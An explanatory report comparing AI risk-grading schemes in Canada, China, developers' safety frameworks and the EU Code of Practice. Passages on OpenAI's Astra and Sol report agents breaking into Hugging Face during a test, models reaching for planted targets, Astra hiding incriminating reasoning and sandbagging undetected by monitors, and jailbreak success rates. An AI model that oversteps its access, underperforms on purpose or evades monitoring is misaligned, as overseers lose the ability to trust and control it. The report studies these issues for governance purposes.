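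None of the scored questions in this assessment is about how many people the system affects, so a model that sorts 300 claims a year could get the same 30 points as one that sorts 300,000.

Two of the answers also seem to contradict each other. The department received 4 risk points for answering that the system connects to other IT systems, and 1 mitigation point for answering that it uses the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. The mitigation point made no difference here, but in the disability example, where the 62nd point decides the level, the same mistake would have moved the system down from Level III.

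### Who set the weights

The Treasury Board team that maintains the tool chose the points for each question by judging how much the question matters compared with the others. Kaye interviewed two members of the team in March 2024 for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. She does not mention a formal method for setting the points, such as pairwise comparison, or any check of the points against complaints or errors from systems already in use.

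The questionnaire has grown over the years. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had around 57 questions, while the current edition has 106. New questions bring new points, so the balance between areas shifts even if nobody sets out to change it:

| Area | Earlier edition | Share | Current edition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
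| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |

Data had the highest maximum score in both editions, although impact has more questions. In the current edition, a data question is worth up to 3.4 points on average and an impact question up to 2.6. Kaye reports that the team added questions about personal and de-identified information over time, which explains some of the points but not why each question is worth so much.

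A practical argument for the weighting is that points for data are harder to dispute. Whether a system uses personal information is a documented fact, but the team that built the system has to predict its effect on people's dignity. Bad data also cause many of the errors that harm people.

But the weighting gives odd results at the extremes. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would reach 31%, which is Level II. Adding the maximum for project and decision would bring it to 82 points, or 49%, which is still Level II. No real system would score zero on data, but one could come fairly close. For example, a department might stop people's disability payments using a simple formula and one field from its own records. This could ruin people who depend on the money, but the simple data would still keep the score down. The insurance model had the opposite balance, with 18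 of its 30 points from data and only 9 from impact.

### When the answer is unknown

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions, because the department gets no points for a danger it hasn't looked into.

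In the disability example, suppose the department doesn't know whether the system will combine data from several sources. A "yes" was worth 4 points in the insurance assessment. If it is worth 4 in this one too, answering "unknown" lowers the raw score from 88 to 84, which is just under 50%, and the system drops to Level II with no new safeguards. A department that found that the answer was yes would have to meet stricter requirements for the same system.

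The rule makes some sense for the first assessment, when nobody has built the system and many answers are guesses. By the second assessment, the department should know how its system works. Counting any remaining unknown as the highest-scoring option would give departments a reason to find out the answer.

A few points can also decide the level when a department's total is near a border. The Treasury Board publishes the bands in whole percentages without a rule for rounding, so a total of 85 points, or 50.3%, falls between Levels II and III. Anyone can try out answers in advance, because the online questionnaire is open source. The Government of Canada invites people to use its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* as many times as they need and keeps no copy of what they enter. A team can find out early which design choices will bring stricter duties. It can also change its answers until it gets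 the level it wants, although the final answers are published, so others can at least question them.

### What publication has achieved

By August 2024, Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments, nearly half covering systems at the immigration department. Kaye doesn't report how many systems received each level, though that count would be useful. If almost all were at Levels I and II, that could mean departments automate only minor decisions, or that the questionnaire rarely produces a high score. The insurance assessment is only one case, so it can't settle this.

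Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the tool, told Kaye that the assessments had improved since 2019 but still varied in quality. IT departments often wrote the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to judge a system's effects on people. His team offers advice, but departments don't have to take it. Who writes an assessment can affect its score, because a programmer and a lawyer might reasonably choose different answers about the same effect on someone's rights.

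For people outside government, the answers have been more useful than the level. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, was surprised to find an extra document published with the assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. It contained an analysis of how the tool treats people of different ages and genders. He and his colleagues learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department sorts applicants. A lawyer can use that information in a client's case, but could learn very little from "Level II" about why the tool flagged the client.

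### China's grading principles

In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is non-binding guidance. They count nearly thirty risks in it, from politically sensitive content to loss of human control over AI.

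The first version, from 2024, had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, the second version grades risks by three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for and where
- the system's level of intelligence
- the scale of use

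The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

The Chinese factors fit fairly well with the division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A more capable system can do more kinds of damage, a larger scale exposes more people, and the scenario affects how badly an error would hurt them. Scale is the clearest difference from the Canadian assessment of the insurance model. Under the Chinese factors, a large job platform could get a higher grade than a small firm using the same hiring software.

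Sheehan and Singer describe China's grading system as relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and say that the framework calls on regulators in each sector to adapt it. A health regulator and a financial regulator could therefore draw the line between "considerable" and "major" in different places. Different lines might be right, since a one-in-a-thousand error has different consequences in a drug dose than in a loan offer, but "major" risks would then not be comparable across sectors.

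Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading. It published a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, its task (such as producing content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself) and its intelligence, then grades it by how probable its risks are and how severe their effects would be. The article doesn't list scale as a basis for classification, though scale could still affect severity.

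The draft also has five levels, which China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. They are probably the same five as in the framework. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

The standard is not final. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month comment period unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists the same date. The period would be exactly 60 days if the year were 2026, so the date may be an error that one page copied from another. TC260 released a new version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. It keeps an appendix on grading principles and has another on managing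 the risks of AI agents. The final standard may have to change to match the new version.

National standards of this type are usually recommended rather than mandatory. China Briefing still expects the grades to have practical effects, because regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, and state-owned companies may require suppliers to follow them. China Briefing belongs to a consultancy that sells compliance services, so it has some interest in making the standard sound important. But TC260 has already called for participants to draft related documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, which suggests that it expects those sectors to use the grades.

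### Adding up the risks or taking the worst

The most important difference between the Canadian and Chinese schemes is how they combine several judgments into one grade. Canada adds them. The Chinese draft applies what China Briefing calls the highest and strictest standard, which presumably means that an application gets the level of its most serious risk. Take a warehouse robot and a companion chatbot, with each domain graded from 1 (low) to 5 (extraordinarily major):

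| Domain | Warehouse robot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | 1 | 2 |
| Information | 1 | 3 |
| Physical world | 4 | 1 |
| Cognition and derivative risks | 1 | 3 |
| Ethics | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **8** | **12** |
| **Highest** | **4** | **3** |

The chatbot ranks first if the grades are added, and the robot ranks first if only the highest grade counts. The second rule seems better for a robot that could crush someone, because handling information safely doesn't reduce that danger. An additive score can hide one severe danger behind low points elsewhere, as with the simple formula that stops disability payments. But the Chinese rule, which uses the highest grade, rates the chatbot the same as a product with a single grade of 3 and low grades everywhere else, although the chatbot could harm its users in three ways at once.

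Taking the highest grade is also more sensitive to a single mistake than adding up scores. Suppose an assessor checks 20 risks in an application that deserves the lowest level, with a 5% chance of overrating each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and one is enough to raise the overall grade. The same mistake would add a few points to a sum, and an underrated risk might cancel it out. The operator of a low-risk product therefore has good reason to get a second opinion on the one risk that sets its grade.

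Canada's and China's grades rest on much the same evidence, though Canada's numbers make its grade look more objective. "Little to no impact" is a judgment even when it is scored as 1 point. The points do let people trace a level back to particular answers and dispute each one, as with the insurance claimants. An official who reads only "relatively serious" would have to ask for the reasoning. China's draft could offer the same benefit without points if it required companies to publish their reasons for each domain, and it would avoid the false precision of treating a system that scores 50% as different in kind from one that scores 51%.

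The Chinese draft requires assessors to judge probability, which is especially hard to grade in words. An operator can count cases of common failures, such as a chatbot giving wrong advice, but there may be no cases of the worst harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which sorts kinds of risk from the most capable AI rather than single products, finds that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood. It defines catastrophic risks as widespread harms that are difficult to reverse and may threaten humanity's long-term survival. For these risks, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting limits in advance, neither of which requires an estimate of how likely the harm is.

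Both schemes rely on the people who build or run a system to grade it, and both give them a reason to give it a low grade. China Briefing advises companies to design their products and human oversight around a target level, because lowering the grade of a finished product costs much more. Following this advice also helps the public if a company adds a human check on risky decisions or keeps the product out of hospitals, but less so if it only changes the description of the task from "control" to "decision support" while its staff approve every output without reading it.

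## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Canada and China grade a system largely by what people use it for. Companies that build general-purpose AI models cannot easily do this, because the same model may write a bedtime story for one customer and test a bank's defences for another. They mostly rank models by capability instead, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published such promises.

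OpenAI's promises are the most useful to follow in detail, because one of its models reached the top level in 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published, and OpenAI applied that version's thresholds in September 2026.

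### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the survey of 272 experts, the highest level of harm began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An attack that killed 5,000 people would therefore be severe under OpenAI's framework but rate 4 out of 5 in the survey. A loss of $300 billion would meet OpenAI's threshold and rate 5 in the survey.

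OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could be as large as the definition requires
- net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
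- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent or repair it

Three kinds of ability meet all five: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

Persuasion was on OpenAI's list until April 2025, when the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It now relies on other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigns. A slow loss of trust in the news fits the criteria poorly because it takes years to develop and people were spreading lies long before 2021. Yet the expert panel ranked false information among its five most severe risks.

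OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. So whether OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk depends on whether the company or a legislature chose the criteria.

The requirement that a risk be measurable also keeps some grave dangers off the main list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, called research categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The second list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests. OpenAI studies these risks and has planned responses to them. A risk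 on the main list is not necessarily more dangerous than one on the second.

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. An earlier version of the framework also had Low and Medium, which OpenAI removed because they played no practical part in its work.

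| Ability | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person | Security against theft; protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus protection against the model acting on its own in large-scale internal use |
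| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security against theft |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, because a Critical model could do severe damage before any customer has access to it. For all three abilities, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

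In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't attach a probability to "sufficiently". An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a required level of assurance. It also raises concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. That threshold matters most because it is the only one at the High level that explicitly requires protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. The High threshold for self-improvement requires only stronger security, even though a model that reaches it could do an engineer's work for every researcher in the company.

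### How a model gets its level

OpenAI first runs automated tests, and a model that reaches a preset score on one of them may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

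The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff that weighs all the evidence and recommends a level. A second report covers the safeguards and the residual risk in the planned release. For instance, staff can argue that misuse is under control by showing that the model resists attempts to get around its refusals, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

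OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model after adding safeguards, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model that refused every test question about viruses would pass, even if a cleverly worded request could still get an answer.

The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. As with the Canadian questionnaire, the organisation that wants to use a system also grades it, though here it wrote the grading rules as well.

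### From High to Critical in seven months

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though any new model could be High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated a model, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in this area for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without establishing that the model had definitely reached the threshold. Since then, OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, uses separate classifiers to detect abuse, and reviews past activity to find abusers.

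On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating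 system. In the browser, it combined unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't quite match the threshold, which requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI doesn't state which of the two cyber conditions Astra met, and writes that it based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. Leaning towards the higher level is sensible when underrating the risk could do much more harm than overrating it. It also means that another company could in good faith choose High based on the same results.

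The rating had drawbacks. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. After release, only a small group of testers could at first use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI acknowledged that this would block some legitimate efforts to fix software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

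Whether OpenAI kept to its own rules is less clear. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August and rated Astra Critical two weeks later. It also continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, although the guideline was to halt until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. In its defence, the rating wasn't final until 1 September, when the announcement of the rating also described the new safeguards. But version 2 contains no standard for the Critical level, so readers can check those safeguards only against OpenAI's own description.

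Astra went on sale in stages from 3 September, first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true figure should be lower, because real attempts aren't independent and the classifiers and account checks would stop some that get past the refusals, but refusals alone could not prevent misuse of a model this capable.

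The monitoring has a weakness too, because it relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors didn't catch it. OpenAI stresses that these findings mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer safety rules than Sol.

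### How other developers draw the line

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026. The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons resemble OpenAI's. CB-1 covers giving people with basic training help with known weapons, while CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which would put it at roughly the High level on OpenAI's scale.

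Testing whether a model has moved from CB-1 to CB-2 is hard. Evaluators can compare a model's advice about a known virus with what experts already know, but they have no such reference for a weapon that nobody has made. Deciding that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore requires more expert judgment than deciding that it has reached CB-1.

The companies differ more in what they promise to do. Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but under version 3 of its framework it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's guideline for Critical models has no such exception, although its framework takes competitors' behaviour into account in another way.

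Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set these levels, the company identifies the main routes to severe harm in a field and the minimum ability a model would need to make each one possible. It also runs early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level.

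In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes, then described scenarios that could produce them and asked how much a model would contribute to each. A model was High if it gave significant help with a scenario but did not make it possible, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, in which case Meta would stop developing it.

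Meta's approach comes closer to assessing risk because it considers the planned release and whether safeguards would work. But a model's level depends partly on whether it would "uniquely" enable an attack, and therefore on what else is available. If two companies finish equally dangerous models a month apart, the first might meet that condition while the second wouldn't.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

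Companies mostly measure ability because they can do it before release. Harm takes longer to show up, and OpenAI deliberately set its criteria to select harms that nobody has caused before, so there are no past cases to estimate their likelihood from. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, which is a poor approach when the harm may be irreversible. Companies can also use a threshold to decide when to prepare. OpenAI had less than four weeks between suspecting that Astra was Critical and releasing it, but it had been building cyber safeguards since the High rating in February.

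One objection to capability thresholds is that risk also depends on who uses the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital's network from 1% to 3%. If the company gives it to 500 vetted security specialists and one of them misuses it once, the expected number of extra break-ins is 0.02. If 100 million people can use it and one in a million tries once, there are 100 attempts and an expected 2 extra break-ins. The second release causes 100 times as many expected extra break-ins, even though the model's capability level is the same in both cases.

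OpenAI considers users and deployment when it assesses safeguards, so the capability level mainly determines when that assessment must happen. The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act has a similar role. This approach works well only if the assessment is thorough, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

A capability level also does not measure how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so a company that looked only at capability would watch the wrong model for this problem. The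 tests were simulations, and a model that behaves well in them may still misbehave in some real tasks.

The incident supports the same conclusion, since OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when it happened. The company now wants some documentation to be required regardless of a model's capability level. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

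The tests can fail even to measure ability. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that the test was too easy to measure the limit of its abilities. A model that hid its abilities would be assigned too low a level. This is a practical concern, because monitors failed to catch Astra when it was instructed to underperform. OpenAI plans to respond by finding tests that overcome such behaviour or by assuming the highest plausible ability. The second option is safer, but it relies on the kind of guesswork that measurement was supposed to replace.

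### Baselines that move

Suppose a developer approves each new model if it raises the yearly chance of a severe attack by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the previous model. If the first model brings the chance to 0.1% and each later model adds another 0.1 percentage points, the developer would approve all of the first twelve models, and the chance would reach 1.2%. Under a fixed limit of 0.5%, the sixth model would have failed.

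OpenAI's thresholds partly avoid the shifting-baseline problem, in which a model gets a lower risk level because the previous year's model was nearly as dangerous. The biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and the self-improvement thresholds use researchers' speed in 2024 as the baseline.

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

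The argument for this clause is reasonable. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, strict limits on an equally capable model mostly inconvenience honest customers. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor also limits a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91%, but a rival with the same clause couldn't cite that to justify going below 90%.

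The clause nevertheless makes careful developers' safeguards depend on what the least careful developer does. Once the rival has released its model, the world is already more dangerous, so OpenAI may add little risk by comparison if it weakens its own safeguards. Every company could reason this way in turn, and each could be right that it added little risk while the total grew. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. The clause would be safer if the limit on overall risk were a fixed number that included the risk competitors had already added.

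Shared thresholds would help, because a cautious company would lose less by waiting. OpenAI's leaders proposed some around the start of December 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability. At the first level, they would mainly have to prove that people could still monitor what the model does.

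The proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's list of dangerous tasks, but it is poorly suited to this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

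### Grades for the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score they published the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute any of the scores.

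Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% |
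| Analysis and evaluation: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, so the peer ceiling is more informative. A typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors have already made. Copying would help least with the measurement problems described above, because analysis has the lowest ceiling. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that aren't already on their lists.

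The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Governance should still be the easiest area to fix, since other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. The researchers also found that companies had weakened some promises in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. Phrases such as "may consider" often left it unclear whether a company would pause at all.

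The grades have limits, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. They are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they measure whether a promise exists rather than how good it is. Companies are graded against an ideal taken from an earlier proposal, so a company that disagrees with it will score badly even if its own method is sound. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders. The overall ceiling equals the average of the four areas, which suggests that they carry about equal weight. If so, a ten-point improvement in governance raises a company's score as much as a ten-point improvement in measuring risk. The results predate Anthropic's version 3 and the Astra decision.

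California's SB-53 may discourage companies from making their safety promises more precise. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A broken promise to "halt development" is easier to prove than a broken promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

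## Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Under their own frameworks, developers decide which harms to track and what to do when a model nears a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice limits some of that freedom. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that companies can follow to meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the Act's categories for uses of AI. Companies that follow the procedure must assess four named risks and set risk tiers in advance, but each company still chooses how much risk to accept.

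### Which models the chapter covers

The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Increasing the model to 120 billion parameters would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. A company can make this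 estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, since better data or methods can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

The experts who chaired the drafting worry that the fixed threshold may soon stop picking out only the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest that the European Commission raise the threshold, add capability criteria, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

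The definition has the opposite weakness. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model could drop out of the group when more advanced ones appear, even though it is no safer than before.

### From possible harms to systemic risks

A company first draws up its list of risks. These four are always on it:

| Specified risk | What the company must assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful |
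| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The company must also look for other systemic risks among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples range from major accidents to discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The company decides which of these are systemic by checking them against the Act's definition and considering factors such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.

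The chapter sorts the sources of these risks into three groups. The first two are capabilities and propensities, which are tendencies such as deceiving people or disregarding the law. The third covers affordances, such as a model's access to tools, and other circumstances, such as the number of users and the strength of potential victims' defences. The third group therefore includes exposure and vulnerability, which developers' capability thresholds mostly leave out.

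### Cyber offence, step by step

A company about to release a model that is good at programming would start with scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records.

Next, the provider gathers evidence. Incident databases and interviews with security experts can show how often gangs already attack hospitals. Tests of the model must at least match the skills of the attackers in the scenario, because a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

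The company then models the path from the gang's first request to the locked records, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. If gangs make 200 attempts a year and the model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, it adds six successful attacks a year. The chapter doesn't require such numbers, so a company may instead rate the risk "moderate" or place it in a risk matrix.

It compares the results with tiers that it has already defined, which might look like this:

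| Tier | The model can | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Help a beginner break into a poorly defended network | Refusals, abuse detection, protection against theft |
| 3 | Break into well-defended networks by itself | Access for vetted users only |

Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company always has another limit to watch for. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach that tier.

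Suppose Tier 3 starts at a 60% success rate on simulated networks, and a company's new model scores 40%. The company must add a safety margin for possible errors in its tests. If better tools raised its previous model's score by 15 points after release, it could use 15 points as the margin and count the new model's score as 55%, which is still Tier 2. If the new model had scored 46%, the same margin would bring it to 61%, and the company would have to treat it as Tier 3.

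The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail. Suppose the company accepts at most one extra successful attack a year, and its tests suggest that the safeguards would prevent 90% of the six attacks. That leaves 0.6 attacks a year, which is acceptable. If the company assumes that attackers will get around some safeguards and that only 80% of attacks will be prevented, 1.2 remain, which is over the limit. The company would then have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and assess the risk again.

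The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin without specifying its size, so the company's choice between 80% and 90% determines whether the model goes on sale. The company must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the chapter gives no method for combining the separate risks.

### Who decides what is acceptable

A second company could set its limit at five extra attacks a year and release the same model on the same evidence. Each company has to justify its limit to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the chapter gives no number the office could check it against.

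CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company can't adjust its risk tolerance just before a release, because it sets its criteria beforehand. The company can still revise its framework, but it must then record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

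METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a sample framework based mainly on the chapter. Anyone may copy it, which should make frameworks easier to compare, but companies can still fill in different limits.

Marta Ziosi, who was a vice-chair of one of the Code's drafting groups, later co-wrote a review that lists the acceptance of risk among the areas with open problems.

### Why these four risks

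The drafters explain the list in a single sentence. They considered the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and took international approaches into account. They don't give separate reasons for each risk.

The legal definition partly explains the choice. In their statement, the chairs say the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. Helping to design a new weapon fits well because weaker models can't do it. Discrimination fits less well because even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. The chapter also requires companies to interpret the list in light of how probable and severe the harm is, which favours risks that could injure many people at once.

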